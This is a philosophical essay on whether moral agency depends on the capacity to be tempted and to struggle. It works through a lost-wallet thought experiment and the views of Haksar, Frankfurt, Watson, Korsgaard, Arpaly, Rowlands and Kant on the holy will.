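# Human weakness and moral agency: whether an agent that never struggles can be fully moral

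## The claim that morality depends on human weakness

Much of what people call moral conduct involves doing things they would rather not do, such as keeping promises that have become inconvenient, admitting mistakes, and returning money that nobody saw them pick up. Many have concluded from this that morality matters to human beings partly because they are weak, tempted and unsure, and that a being without these troubles would not be fully a moral agent. An opposing view goes back to Aristotle, who held that the best person does right without an inner struggle. The dispute is hard to settle partly because the first view combines several similar-sounding claims.

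### Four finders of a lost wallet

Suppose four agents each find a wallet on the pavement with $200 and the owner's address inside, and each returns it with the money untouched.

- The unreflective finder happens to feel like returning it. He never asks himself whether he should, and on a day when he felt like keeping it he would have kept it.
- The tempted finder wants the money badly. She judges that keeping it would be wrong, argues with herself the whole way to the owner's door, and hands it over.
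- The decent finder knows that people pocket wallets and knows why they shouldn't. He just feels no pull. With his rent overdue he might feel one.
- The flawless finder has perfect moral capacities, and no sum of money could tempt it. It need not know everything, so it might still ring the wrong doorbell.

The owner cannot tell from her doorstep which of them she is dealing with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* warns that it is reckless to credit someone with a virtue because of a single act, especially without knowing the person's reasons.

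A *moral agent* is a being whose conduct others can judge right or wrong and whom they can hold to moral demands. A dog that returns the wallet is not one. *Moral responsibility* means being a fitting target of praise or blame for what one does. The two usually go together. Vinit Haksar (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral agents*, defines moral agents as those who are accountable for at least some of their conduct, and who have duties and are therefore open to praise and blame. He distinguishes them from moral recipients, the beings to whom others owe consideration for their own sakes. For utilitarians, animals are recipients but not agents. So denying that the flawless finder is a moral agent does not imply that anyone may treat it as they please.

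Only the tempted finder has a *temptation*, a desire that pulls against what she judges right, so only she has to *struggle* to act on her judgment against that desire. In *A Manual Of Psychology*, Stout quotes the philosopher and psychologist William James, who says that when the more ideal motive wins, the agent feels that she has taken "the line of greater resistance". The tempted finder shows *self-control*, which Aristotle called continence, because she does right while having to resist a contrary desire. If she had pocketed the cash while still judging that she ought to return it, she would have shown *weakness of will*, which is acting against one's own judgment of what is best.

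*Full virtue* is doing right gladly, with no contrary desire to resist, and the decent finder is the everyday example. A virtue is also a lasting disposition that involves a person's reasons. The unreflective finder therefore lacks full virtue, though he is just as glad and has no contrary desire either, because he merely happened to be inclined to do the right thing. The flawless finder meets the definition as well as the decent finder does. Unlike the decent finder, who might be tempted in a bad month, the flawless finder could never be tempted.

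### Haksar's compact version

Haksar's entry discusses the claim about weakness in a few paragraphs, as part of what he calls the Kantian view of moral agency. He starts with the objection that you would think better of your family for rescuing you from a burning house out of affection than out of a sense of duty. Kantians reply, according to Haksar, that people who rescue you out of affection are not exercising moral agency at that time. They may have exercised it years before, if they cultivated their feelings out of a sense of duty. If the feelings came to them by luck, they may be wonderful and still deserve no moral credit.

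This reply divides conduct into what comes from heredity, from environment and from free will. On the Kantian view, only free will is the agent's own contribution, so people are accountable only for that. People who are tempted to serious crime through no fault of their own are worse off than those without such temptations, and they may deserve credit for overcoming them. Haksar leaves open a case in which the rescuers feel a selfish urge to run from the fire but overcome it because they love you, with no thought of duty. These rescuers do struggle, but love plays the role that the Kantian reserves for duty.

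He illustrates luck with a remark by Ludwig Wittgenstein about G. E. Moore, a fellow Cambridge philosopher whom friends admired for his innocence and lack of vanity. Wittgenstein allowed that these qualities might be lovable but thought Moore deserved no credit for them, because his innocence came from "a natural absence of a temptation" and was not "the innocence a man has fought for".

*A Philosopher's Character*, a London Review of Books review of Paul Levy's book about Moore, quotes more of what Wittgenstein said, and the longer version complicates the shorter one. Wittgenstein liked and greatly respected Moore, but Moore did not warm his heart, because human kindness warmed it most and Moore, like a child, was not kind. He thought Moore had a conscience but lacked warmth. This complaint is separate from the one about Moore's innocence, since a man could fight hard for his innocence and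 still be cold, or be kind by nature without having fought for anything.

The other half of Haksar's case comes from a lecture that James printed in *Talks To Teachers On Psychology*. It begins with his summer visit to the Assembly Grounds on Chautauqua Lake, where he went for a day and stayed a week. The place had a college, a chorus of seven hundred, daily lectures and ice-cream soda, and it had no poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. Yet when he left, he caught himself sighing with relief. He decided that the place lacked struggle, because its ideals had been achieved so completely that no trace of the struggle for them remained.

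He revised that verdict twice. From the train near Buffalo, he saw a workman on the edge of a high iron frame and realised that he had been overlooking the heroism all around him, on railway bridges and freight trains and in mines. For a while he thought that labourers' toil was the only genuine virtue, but then he found that toil alone did not satisfy him either. He observed that people raise monuments to soldiers, whose conditions are even harsher, but not to the labourers who dig the subway, because they suppose that the soldiers followed an ideal and the labourers did not. He concluded that a significant life needs both an ideal, consciously held and new to the person who holds it, and the courage and endurance to pursue it. Forced to choose, he put the "fighting virtue" ahead of intellectual breadth.

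James, however, is discussing a wider range of struggles than the finder's temptation. A labourer who endures a sore back is struggling, but the soreness need not tempt him to do anything wrong. In the lecture, "significance" means roughly what makes a life worth an onlooker's admiration, and such admiration includes much besides moral praise. Haksar adopts the idea and uses it just as broadly. His examples of admirable struggle include fighting disease, climbing mountains and solving mathematical problems.

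Haksar extends the mathematical example to computers, arguing that there is nothing heroic about a computer solving a problem, however ingenious the solution. He thinks admiration for struggle depends on what the effort is like for the one who makes it, and he holds that robots, corporations and states have no inner life. Here he draws on C. A. Campbell's account of how moral effort feels to the person making it. An opponent may say that temptation needs no inner life, since it can be described as a set of dispositions, in terms of what the agent would do under slightly different conditions. A machine could then be tempted. Kantians answer that moral effort makes sense only from the agent's own point of view. Whichever side is right, the computer is a poor comparison for the flawless finder. Haksar considers the computer unheroic because it has no inner life, whereas the flawless finder may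 have as rich an inner life as anyone and lack only one kind of desire.

### Four claims in one

At least four separate claims are at work in this material.

1. The *obligation claim*: duties and moral rules apply only to beings that can be drawn away from the good.
2. The *credit claim*: right action earns more praise the harder the agent had to struggle.
3. The *agency claim*: a being incapable of struggle is not a full moral agent.
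4. The *understanding claim*: nobody can fully grasp morality without having known weakness, doubt or failure.

Each claim has a different implication for the wallets. If the obligation claim is true, the flawless finder returned the wallet but had no duty to. Under the credit claim, the tempted finder's act deserves more credit than the decent finder's. Under the agency claim, the decent finder is a full moral agent but the flawless finder is not. And if the understanding claim is true, the flawless finder doesn't fully understand what it did, however good its reasons sounded.

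Wittgenstein's remark about fought-for innocence supports only the credit claim. He never suggested that Moore had no duties. The obligation claim is closest to Kant, who contrasts human beings with a holy will, which by its nature always wills what the moral law requires. The best text for the understanding claim is a passage by Fitz-James Stephen that James quotes near the end of his lecture. Stephen imagines future steamships so large that their passengers cross the Atlantic without noticing that they have left land, and a future life just as smooth. He thinks such passengers are unlikely to know the ocean as well as people who fought it for years in small boats. His complaint is about their knowledge, and he doesn't consider whether they deserve less praise.

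People can therefore consistently accept one claim and reject another. Someone might admire the tempted finder most but think that all four agents had the same duty to return the wallet. She accepts the credit claim and rejects the obligation claim. Her neighbour might think that only beings who could be tempted count as full moral agents, but give no extra credit for struggling. He accepts the agency claim without the credit claim and may well prefer the decent finder. A third person could accept only the understanding claim, thinking that struggle adds nothing to praise but still not wanting a juror at a theft trial who had never wanted what belonged to someone else.

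Someone can also reject several of these claims together. Haksar contrasts the Kantian view with one based on David Hume, on which people earn moral praise by promoting social welfare, provided that their conduct reflects their character. The decent finder passes this test and so, it seems, does the flawless finder. The unreflective finder passes only if his wish to return wallets is a settled trait rather than a whim. It doesn't matter how hard any of them found it to return the wallet, so a Humean of this sort has no reason to accept the credit claim or the agency claim.

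Someone can also be subject to moral demands without deserving to suffer for breaking them. Haksar points out that adults tell a two-year-old that it ought not to kill, and may even punish it when that does some good, without believing that it would be fair for the child to suffer for its wrongs in another world. Adults apply moral language to the child before it is a moral agent in the full Kantian sense.

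The obligation claim and the agency claim are harder to separate, and whether it can be done depends on how a moral agent is defined. On Haksar's definition, moral agents are by nature subject to duties. Anyone who accepts both this definition and the obligation claim must conclude that the flawless finder, having no duties, is not a moral agent. Someone who accepts the obligation claim but rejects the agency claim has to say that a being can be subject to moral standards that are not commands to it. The flawless finder would then act rightly and be a full moral agent, even though it had no duty to act as it did.

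### Actual struggle, past struggle and the capacity for it

"Struggle" can also refer to either a present struggle or a past one. The tempted finder struggles on the way to the owner's door. The decent finder does not, but he may have done so once. Suppose that at nineteen he went through coat pockets at parties, was ashamed of it, and spent some years breaking the habit. Suppose another decent finder has an easy temper, had a comfortable childhood, and has never wanted anyone else's money. When they find the wallet, the two behave alike and feel alike. The Kantian reply about the burning house still distinguishes them, because the reformed man cultivated his honesty and the other man was lucky. Wittgenstein's phrase about an innocence that a man has fought for seems to fit the reformed man too, though it could also describe someone who is still fighting.

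Both decent finders could also be tempted. If the sum were $40,000, or if a child fell ill, either might have to argue with himself. Compared with the lucky man, the flawless finder lacks only this capacity for struggle.

The credit claim, as worded, is about actual struggle, though someone who sides with the reformed man will want to extend it to past struggle. The understanding claim requires that a person have known weakness, doubt or failure in the past. The obligation claim and the agency claim require only the capacity to struggle. If the agency claim required actual struggle, the decent finder would stop being a full moral agent every time honesty came easily to him, which few people would accept. The Kantian view of the fire is milder. It holds that rescuers who act from affection are not exercising their agency at that moment, though they remain agents.

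### Two ways of having no struggle

A struggle requires both a judgment about what is right and a desire that conflicts with it. The unreflective finder has many desires, no doubt including some bad ones, but has made no judgment for them to conflict with. The flawless finder has made the judgment but has no desire that conflicts with it. So neither of them struggles, and neither can show weakness of will, which also requires both a judgment and a conflicting desire.

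The unreflective finder and the decent finder look identical on the day, but a change in their desires would reveal a difference. If the unreflective finder woke up wanting money, he would keep the wallet, with as little struggle as he would have had in returning it. The same desire would turn the decent finder into the tempted finder. The experiment can't be run on the flawless finder, whose description rules out such a change.

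Moore had a conscience, but if Wittgenstein was right about him, he had no temptations to struggle against. The two-year-old doesn't struggle, largely because it doesn't reflect. It has many desires that would be temptations if it yet judged anything to be wrong. Haksar's computer has no inner life, so it has neither temptations nor the capacity to reflect. The unreflective finder and the flawless finder both act without struggle, but only the unreflective finder doesn't care whether the act is right.

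## Why agents that want but do not reflect seem less responsible

An unreflective person who finds a wallet may return it because he feels like it, but on another day he would have kept it just as readily. Most people would hesitate to give him much credit. It is less obvious whether he lacks the habit of thinking about his own desires, a grasp of why the wallet matters to its owner, or simply an inner conflict. The best-known answer comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who thought such agents differ from others because they don't care which of their desires moves them.

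### Desires about desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) distinguishes two kinds of desire. A *first-order desire*, which many animals have, is a desire to do or not do something. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire, such as a wish that one wanted to exercise.

Many desires never lead to action, and Frankfurt reserves the word *will* for a desire that moves the agent all the way to action or would do so if he acted. This lets him separate two kinds of second-order desire. He imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them better if he knew what their craving was like. The physician wants to want the drug, but he has no wish to take it, and he might sensibly put it out of his reach before inducing the craving. By contrast, another man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be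 what moves him to act. He wants that desire to be his will, which Frankfurt calls a *second-order volition*.

Frankfurt thinks that second-order volitions are essential to being a person. A *wanton* has first-order desires but no second-order volitions, so he doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act. Frankfurt counts as wantons all non-human animals that have desires, all very young children, and perhaps some adults. Other adults act wantonly some of the time. A wanton can postpone a pleasure and reason carefully about how to get what he wants, but he never considers whether his desires are worth having. Frankfurt concedes in a footnote that his use of "person" is somewhat arbitrary, because a creature with second-order desires but no second-order volitions would still differ a good deal from a brute animal.

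### Three addicts

Frankfurt's main illustration involves three drug addicts with the same physical addiction, none of whom can resist the drug.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. Because he has sided with that desire, he can sensibly say that the force that makes him take the drug is not his own, even though the craving is one of his desires.

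The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he has no preference about which one he acts on. Frankfurt won't call him neutral, since that would suggest he had considered both desires and found them equally acceptable. One desire will go unsatisfied, which may be unpleasant, but he can neither win nor lose because he has no stake in the outcome.

The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. If his craving began to fade, he would do what he could to revive it. He takes the drug both because he is addicted and because he wants this desire to move him.

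Of the three addicts, only the unwilling one struggles against a desire. The wanton addict has conflicting desires, as does a dog that wants the sausage on the table and remembers the shouting last time, but an agent has to take a side to struggle. Weakness also requires this ability, because a craving can tempt only someone who is able to side against it. For the wanton, the craving is one more desire, stronger or weaker than the rest, and he doesn't fall short of any standard of his own when he acts on it. Taking a side doesn't guarantee that the opposing desire is a temptation, though, because second-order volitions, as Frankfurt notes, need not be moral and can be capricious. A burglar may want his greed to defeat his nerves, but we wouldn't say that his nerves were tempting him unless he thought burglary was his duty.

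Frankfurt's account suggests that an addict who struggles against his desire may be less responsible than one who welcomes it. The willing addict would take the drug whatever he wanted his will to be, so his will is not free. Yet Frankfurt, who had argued two years earlier that responsibility does not require alternatives, holds that this man takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for it, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by. The unwilling addict takes it against his will, which is normally an excuse. Frankfurt says that the wanton addict lacks free will "by default", but never says outright that he is not responsible. However, he also holds that responsible people act of their own free will, and he explains this in terms of having the will one wants. A wanton has no view about what his will should be, so it is hard to see how he could meet this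 condition.

Agents can therefore be responsible on this account without struggling. Frankfurt says that some people are naturally moved by kindness when they want to be kind, without needing energetic self-control, and the decent finder seems to be one of them. But he denies that any "suprahuman beings" whose wills are necessarily free would be persons, because the freedom of their wills could never be a problem for them. That might exclude the flawless finder, though not for being a wanton, since it may care a great deal about what moves it.

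### Korsgaard on stepping back from a desire

Frankfurt describes how a person's will is arranged, but he says less about why anyone with such a will should need to justify acting on a desire. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard takes up that problem in *The Sources of Normativity*, her Tanner Lectures of 1992. She says that a lower animal's attention is fixed on the world and that "its desires are its will". Human beings can turn their attention to the desire itself and, with some distance from it, ask whether it is really a reason to act. The desire alone can't settle that question, because it is what is in doubt. They need a reason, and Korsgaard thinks that to call a desire a reason is to say that it has survived this scrutiny. In her Kantian version of the test, the agent asks whether she could will, as a law, the principle of acting on that desire.

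The tempted finder wants to keep the $200, asks herself whether wanting it is a reason to keep it, and decides that it isn't. For Korsgaard, obligation comes from this kind of rejection. The finder might still keep the money. Korsgaard borrows a distinction between power and authority from the eighteenth-century moralist Joseph Butler. Reflection doesn't have irresistible power over people, but they punish themselves with guilt and regret when they act against their own conclusions, which shows that they accept its authority. A wanton has reached no such conclusion, so he has no reason to feel guilty for acting against one.

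Reflection doesn't require a bad desire. A decent person who finds a wallet can step back from his wish to return it, see nothing wrong with that wish, and take the wallet to its owner. He has distance from his desire without struggling against it. If Korsgaard's argument works, it supports a link between reflection and responsibility but gives struggle no special role.

She also changes the verdict on adults who act like wantons, arguing in a footnote that a human person cannot really be one. Because human consciousness is reflective, a person has to act on reasons. Someone who follows every passing desire must therefore be treating the desire of the moment as a reason, and her commitment to that principle counts as a second-order volition. If the unreflective finder is a normal adult, he has a policy, though a poor one, and other people can ask him to defend it. This fits how people treat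 one another, since "I just felt like it" is no defence when the owner wants to know where her money went. It may be a stretch to credit a principle to someone who has never thought of one, but for the owner's complaint it is enough that the finder could have asked himself whether his desire was a good reason to act.

Korsgaard acknowledges that this part of her argument shows only that a reflective agent needs some law to live by, not that the law must be moral. An egoist could reflect constantly on her desires, asking only what serves her interests over a lifetime, and still not care about the owner of the wallet. To reach morality, Korsgaard needs the agent to think of herself as a member of a community of all rational beings, which Kant called the Kingdom of Ends.

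### Watson's objection to the hierarchy

In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) objects that Frankfurt never explained why second-order desires should have special standing. Watson points out that they are desires like any others, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires. Someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them wins, and moving up to third-order desires only raises the same problem again.

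Frankfurt anticipated this regress and replied that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders of desire, leaving no further question to ask. Watson objects that this is arbitrary if it means only that the person refuses to go on asking. And if commitment is what matters, he argues, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, without any desires about their desires.

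The objection seems right. A desire doesn't gain authority over other desires by being about them. Frankfurt's three addicts still differ from one another, but orders of desire can't fully explain how.

Watson's own explanation relies on the difference between wanting something and valuing it. He describes a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees any value in the act, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh, but both still want to do it. On Watson's account, a person's values are the principles and ends that he would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving himself, as making up a good and defensible life. When people decide what to do, they usually ask which action is most worth doing, and seldom which desire they would like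 to be moved by. Once they judge that an action is best, they naturally want to be moved by the desire to do it, so the second-order volition results from the judgment.

Watson's account describes the tempted finder better than Frankfurt's does, because she can argue with herself about whether to return the money without thinking about her own desires. To be tempted, she needs a judgment about what is worth doing and a desire that does not depend on that judgment. The wanton addict has only desires, so Watson can explain his lack of struggle as well as Frankfurt can. But on Watson's explanation, the addict's main deficiency is that he makes no judgments about what is worth doing, and any failure to examine his desires is secondary.

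Watson ends by comparing what motivates God, animals and human beings. God, as traditionally conceived, has only one source of motivation, his judgment of what is good, so he could never act against it. Animals also have only one source, appetite and perhaps passion, because they have no values. Human beings have both sources and are "only more or less free agents, typically less". Neither God nor an animal can struggle in Watson's sense, yet he calls God the only completely free agent and thinks animals lack the values that free agency requires. We therefore can't judge how free an agent is from its lack of struggle alone.

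### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Frankfurt and Watson both give priority to what the agent endorses. This works well for addicts, but it gives an odd result for Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who befriends Jim and helps him escape from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and resolves to turn him in. When he gets the chance, he can't go through with it. He accuses himself of weakness and decides that being good is so hard he might as well stay bad.

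Huck's feeling for Jim conflicts with what he judges right, so by definition it is a temptation, and he shows weakness of will when he gives in to it. In Frankfurt's terms he resembles the unwilling addict, because the desire that moves him is not the one he has sided with. It seems to follow that he helps Jim against his will and deserves little credit. Watson might be able to avoid this conclusion. He notes that people can feel guilty about breaking a rule drilled into them by their upbringing, even when they no longer see any justification for it, and he denies that such a rule is one of their values. Perhaps Huck's conscience is only upbringing of this kind, but he deliberates and reaches a conclusion about what he should do, which looks very much like a judgment.

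Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise anyway, and she builds a theory of praise around cases like his. In *Moral Worth*, she first considers a less generous interpretation by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who sees Huck as a soft-hearted boy too squeamish to see a man in chains. On that reading, Huck does something good by accident. Arpaly prefers a version in which the time on the raft teaches Huck something. He keeps noticing that Jim talks as he does and shares his knowledge, his ignorance and his superstitions. He even surprises himself by apologising to Jim, which would be unthinkable if he saw Jim as less than human. He never concludes that Jim is a person like himself, but he begins to treat him as one. If that is why he can't turn Jim in, he is acting for a morally important reason without knowing that it is one.

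Arpaly's theory is that people deserve praise for a right action when they do it for the reasons that make it right. Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business, fails this test. So does Ron, an invented extremist who believes that murder is wrong only when the victim is Jewish. Ron would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He obeys his conscience, but Tamara's being Jewish isn't what makes killing her wrong. So acting on the thought "I ought to" is not sufficient for praise, and if Arpaly is right about Huck, it isn't necessary either.

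Arpaly adds that praise should increase with the depth of the agent's moral concern. The best signs of depth are what the agent notices, how she feels, and how much it takes to stop her from acting on the concern. Depth doesn't depend on how firmly she endorses the concern, since someone can care deeply about a lover while believing that she shouldn't. Joseph Goebbels complained in his diaries of attacks of "weakness" in which he felt compassion for the victims of the Nazis. Arpaly imagines that one evening, when he is tired, such an attack leads him to let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he acts for the same reason as Huck, the action earns almost no praise, because he usually overcomes his compassion easily and acts on it only when exhausted. Huck acts on his concern for Jim, against his conscience, when he is neither tired nor drunk.

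A defender of reflection can reply that Huck is not a wanton, because he can step back from his desires and does so at length, though badly. His case therefore shows that an agent can deserve praise for acting on a motive he rejects, but not that a being that cannot reflect could deserve the same praise.

Korsgaard (2010) offers another reply in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*. She argues that accounts that trace the beginnings of morality to animal altruism miss *normative self-government*, the capacity to do something because one thinks one ought to. This capacity concerns the form of moral motivation and not merely its content, and she doubts that non-rational animals have it. In these terms, the content of Huck's motive is admirable, but he is not governing himself by it. A boy who gives way to friendship whenever it clashes with his conscience might also hide a friend who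 had poisoned a well. Arpaly can answer that a boy who responds to people as people will also respond to those who drink from the well. But he would then have to weigh his friend against them, and he would do this better if he could think clearly about it. Arpaly herself accepts that some right actions, such as voting for the right candidate, are very hard for people who deliberate badly, and that Huck would be a better person if his convictions were not appalling.

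Arpaly has the stronger case about praise. If Huck can't bring himself to betray Jim because he sees him as a person, it seems perverse to withhold credit because Huck's theory of property is wrong. Korsgaard's point is stronger when people make demands on one another. A demand is useful only if the agent can recognise it as a demand and act on it even when he would rather not.

### Small children and a rescuing elephant

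Suppose a toddler brings her blanket to a crying brother and bites him an hour later. On Frankfurt's account she is a wanton both times. Arpaly's theory allows some praise for the blanket, if her brother's distress is what moved her. The bite is closer to another of Arpaly's examples, in which a woman hurts someone's feelings by saying "shut up", not knowing that it could offend because the phrase is common where she comes from. A child who does not yet understand that a bite hurts her brother as it would hurt her has the same kind of excuse, which she gradually loses as she learns. Strawson, whose essay *Freedom and Resentment* explains responsibility through attitudes such as resentment and indignation, describes young children as a "borderline, penumbral area". *Letting Animals Off the Hook* (Delon 2024) adds that adults hold children to standards that reflect what the children are becoming.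 People may scold both a child and a dog for fighting in the park, but only the child will normally grow into a moral agent.

Animals raise the problem too, and they don't learn to reflect as they mature. Rowlands (2012), in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, describes an elephant named Grace who found Eleanor, the dying matriarch of another family, unable to stand. Grace got her to her feet and gently pushed her to walk. When Eleanor fell again, Grace cried out, tried to lift her, failed, and stayed beside her for an hour as night fell. Rowlands argues that nothing in the concept of moral motivation rules out that Grace acted from compassion, though he doesn't claim to know what she felt.

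Rowlands adds a third category, the *moral subject*, to the usual two of moral agents and moral patients (Haksar's "moral recipients"). A moral subject is a being that moral considerations sometimes motivate to act. An emotion such as compassion can provide that motivation if it is appropriate only when some moral claim is true, for example that this creature's suffering is bad. The animal does not need to be able to think that claim. Rowlands concludes that animals can be moral subjects without being moral agents, and so without being open to praise or blame.

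The Kantian objection is that motives count as moral only if the agent can control them. Rowlands illustrates it with Smith, whose motives are completely hidden from him. Smith steps back when a bus speeds towards him, but has no idea why. He can't resist his motives, so it makes no sense to say that he ought to, and on the Kantian view they therefore aren't moral. Rowlands answers that thinking about a motive doesn't automatically give anyone control over it. As Delon reconstructs the argument, the appeal to control leads to a regress, and Rowlands mocks the faith placed in self-scrutiny as the "miracle-of-the-meta". Watson similarly objected that having second-order desires does not by itself give anyone control.

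Delon then raises a dilemma for Rowlands. On theories like Arpaly's, agents are praiseworthy when they do right for moral reasons. So if Grace does right for moral reasons, she is praiseworthy and therefore responsible to some extent, which Rowlands denies. He can avoid this by making the conditions for responsibility stricter, but the obvious stricter condition is some form of reflection, and he would then have to explain why moral motivation doesn't require reflection too. In *The Moral Agency of Animals*, Ring argues that Rowlands's moral subjects only respond to moral reasons and do not act for them. She also argues that he wrongly denies responsibility to animals because he confuses it with moral autonomy, an ideal that only some humans can aim at.

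The dilemma is less damaging if praise and blame have different conditions. We can admire Grace knowing only that Eleanor's distress moved her, but it is fair to resent a chimpanzee for attacking a weaker one only if the attacker could have taken the other's suffering as a reason to stop. An animal might be moved by distress in one situation and be unable to correct itself in another. Delon sees a practical danger in treating praise and blame alike, because people who start by praising animals for their kindness may go on to condemn predators for their cruelty.

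### Reflection, understanding or struggle

Struggle is the easiest of the three candidates to rule out. The willing addict may be fully responsible without struggling, and the wanton addict seems not to be responsible despite having conflicting desires. Reflection on one's own desires is a stronger candidate because it usually accompanies responsibility. But Watson shows that people can make sound practical judgments without it, and Huck earns praise for a motive that his reflection condemned.

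The view that responsibility depends on understanding reasons fits the cases best, though praise, admiration and blame require different amounts of understanding. Huck's half-conscious grasp that Jim is a person is enough for praise. Grace's response to Eleanor may be enough for some admiration. To be open to blame, an agent must also be able to see that someone else's claim counts against what it wants, and to change course for that reason. This ability is close to Korsgaard's self-government, so an important part of her side's case holds. But the agent mainly needs to be able to think about the other person, which it can do without examining its own desires.

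Lack of reflection lowers responsibility a great deal when it comes from an inability to understand moral claims, but hardly at all when an adult simply doesn't bother to reflect. Arpaly suggests that people have a duty not to be too unreflective about morally important matters. If someone finds a wallet and returns it without reflecting, how much credit he deserves depends on why he felt like returning it. If the thought of the owner's loss played some part, he resembles a woman in one of Arpaly's examples who gives to charity on a Sunday morning because someone has phoned and her credit card is near the bed. She acts for a moral reason but doesn't care very much. If he only felt like walking toward the owner's house, he deserves no credit. If he had kept the money, his failure to ask himself whether he should would not excuse him.

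## Kant on duty and the will that needs no commands

Korsgaard's account of reflection builds on the work of Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who is also the main source of the obligation claim. Kant thought that human beings experience morality as a set of commands because their desires may lead them elsewhere, and that a *holy will*, which by its nature always wills what the moral law requires, needs no commands. He also wrote some notorious lines that seem to give a miserable helper more credit than a cheerful one. Kant did not believe that morality exists only where someone is struggling, though it is easy to merge these ideas into that view. His reasons bear directly on the flawless finder.

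### Why "ought" does not apply to a holy will

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), packs the argument into about three pages. It has six steps.

1. Moral laws are valid for every rational being, so philosophers must derive them from the concept of a rational being in general. Facts about human nature matter only when people apply the laws to human life.
2. Everything in nature follows laws, but only a rational being can act on its idea of a law. This capacity is what Kant means by a will.
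3. If reason alone settled what a being willed, that being would always choose what it recognised as good.
4. Human beings also have *inclinations*, desires that depend on sensation and need, and these do not always agree with reason. A person may therefore see that an action is good and still not do it.
5. For a will like this, the moral law is a constraint. Kant calls the idea of a constraining principle a command, and the formula of the command an *imperative*. Every imperative contains an "ought".
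6. A holy will already wills what the law requires, and nothing in it could lead it elsewhere. There is nothing to constrain, so no imperatives apply to it, and the "ought" is "out of place".

Later in the book, Kant defines obligation as the dependence of an imperfect will on the moral law. He concludes that a holy being has no obligations, which is the obligation claim almost word for word.

On this argument, an agent needs only the capacity to go wrong in order to have a duty. The decent finder feels no pull towards the money, but he has inclinations that might conflict with his reason in a bad month. So he had a duty to return the wallet even though he never felt it as a burden. The flawless finder had no such duty, because a flawless agent cannot go wrong.

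Kant says people need imperatives both because they don't always know which action is good and because they might not do it even if they knew. The flawless finder has perfect moral capacities but may not know where the owner lives. If a neighbour calls out that the owner lives at number 14, she gives the finder information it needs, but nobody has to make it act. So it still seems to have no duties, despite its ignorance.

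This argument depends largely on Kant's use of the word "obligation", which for him involves constraint. Someone who insists that the flawless finder had a duty to return the wallet may mean only that keeping it would have been wrong, and Kant agrees with that. Immediately before he rules out imperatives for a holy will, he writes that a perfectly good will "would thus stand just as much under objective laws". The holy will differs only in needing no constraint to follow them, so the owner has as strong a claim to her money against the flawless finder as against anyone else. Given his definition, Kant's claim that a perfect being has no duties is therefore correct, but it is less dramatic than it sounds.

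### Virtue as strength

Kant reserves the word "virtue" for beings who, like humans, have inclinations that can conflict with duty. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he describes virtue as the moral disposition in conflict and contrasts it with holiness, a complete purity of will that people sometimes flatter themselves they have. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he describes virtue as the strength of a person's maxims (the principles they actually act on) in fulfilling duty. He adds that we can recognise strength only by the obstacles it can overcome, which here are the person's own inclinations.

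Kant then notices that this definition would also fit a holy being, which would have moral strength of will but no impulses standing in its way. So he adds that human virtue involves self-constraint, which a holy being does not need. He also mentions finite holy beings, who have limits but could never be tempted to violate duty. He thinks that for them there would be a doctrine of morals but no doctrine of virtue. The flawless finder is much more like one of these beings than like God.

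For Kant, virtue requires strength, which a person can have without struggling, just as a strong woman can carry a suitcase upstairs without strain. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he says that the true strength of virtue is a mind at rest, with a firm resolution to follow the moral law. He leaves room for a virtuous person who seldom has to fight temptation, provided that she could if she had to.

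Simmons (1989) explains in *Kant on Moral Worth* that Kant also makes it a duty to progress towards holiness, though no one can reach it in this world. Even the virtuous person remains conscious of a continuous tendency to break the moral law, or at least to obey it from mixed motives. Bresolin, in *Kant’s Concept of the Holy Will*, likewise treats the holy will as a model for human beings. Holiness would be a strange goal if the value of morality lay in the struggle, because every step towards it would leave less to struggle against. Aristotle ranked the person with nothing to resist above the person with self-control, and Kant's goal is closer to that ranking than his talk of conflict suggests.

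### Merit and obstacles

Kant comes closest to the credit claim in a short passage of the *Metaphysics of Morals* on *imputation*, which means regarding someone as the author of a deed. He thinks imputation has degrees, which depend on the obstacles the person had to overcome. The natural obstacles, such as fear and desire, come from what he calls sensibility. There is also a "moral obstacle (of duty)", which seems to refer to how strongly duty already requires the act. Merit increases when the natural obstacles are greater and when the ground of duty is weaker. His example is someone who rescues a complete stranger from great distress at considerable sacrifice. A father who made the same sacrifice to rescue his own child would presumably have less merit, because he had a stricter duty to do it.

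Conversely, a wrong action deserves more blame when the natural obstacles are weaker and the duty is stronger, so people deserve less blame for what they do in agitation than for what they do after calm deliberation. If the tempted finder had kept the $200, Kant would blame her less than a rich man who kept it to see whether anyone would notice.

It is less clear that Kant would give the finder much merit for returning the wallet. Shortly before this passage, he explains that people earn merit by doing more than the law can compel them to do, and that someone who does exactly what the law requires does only what she owes. The finder owes the owner the wallet, so she may have earned little merit in this sense, even though she argued with herself all the way to the door. Someone who gave up a day off to trace an owner whose address was missing would deserve more. Kant's version of the credit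 claim is therefore narrower than the usual one, because difficulty increases merit mainly for acts that go beyond what others could demand.

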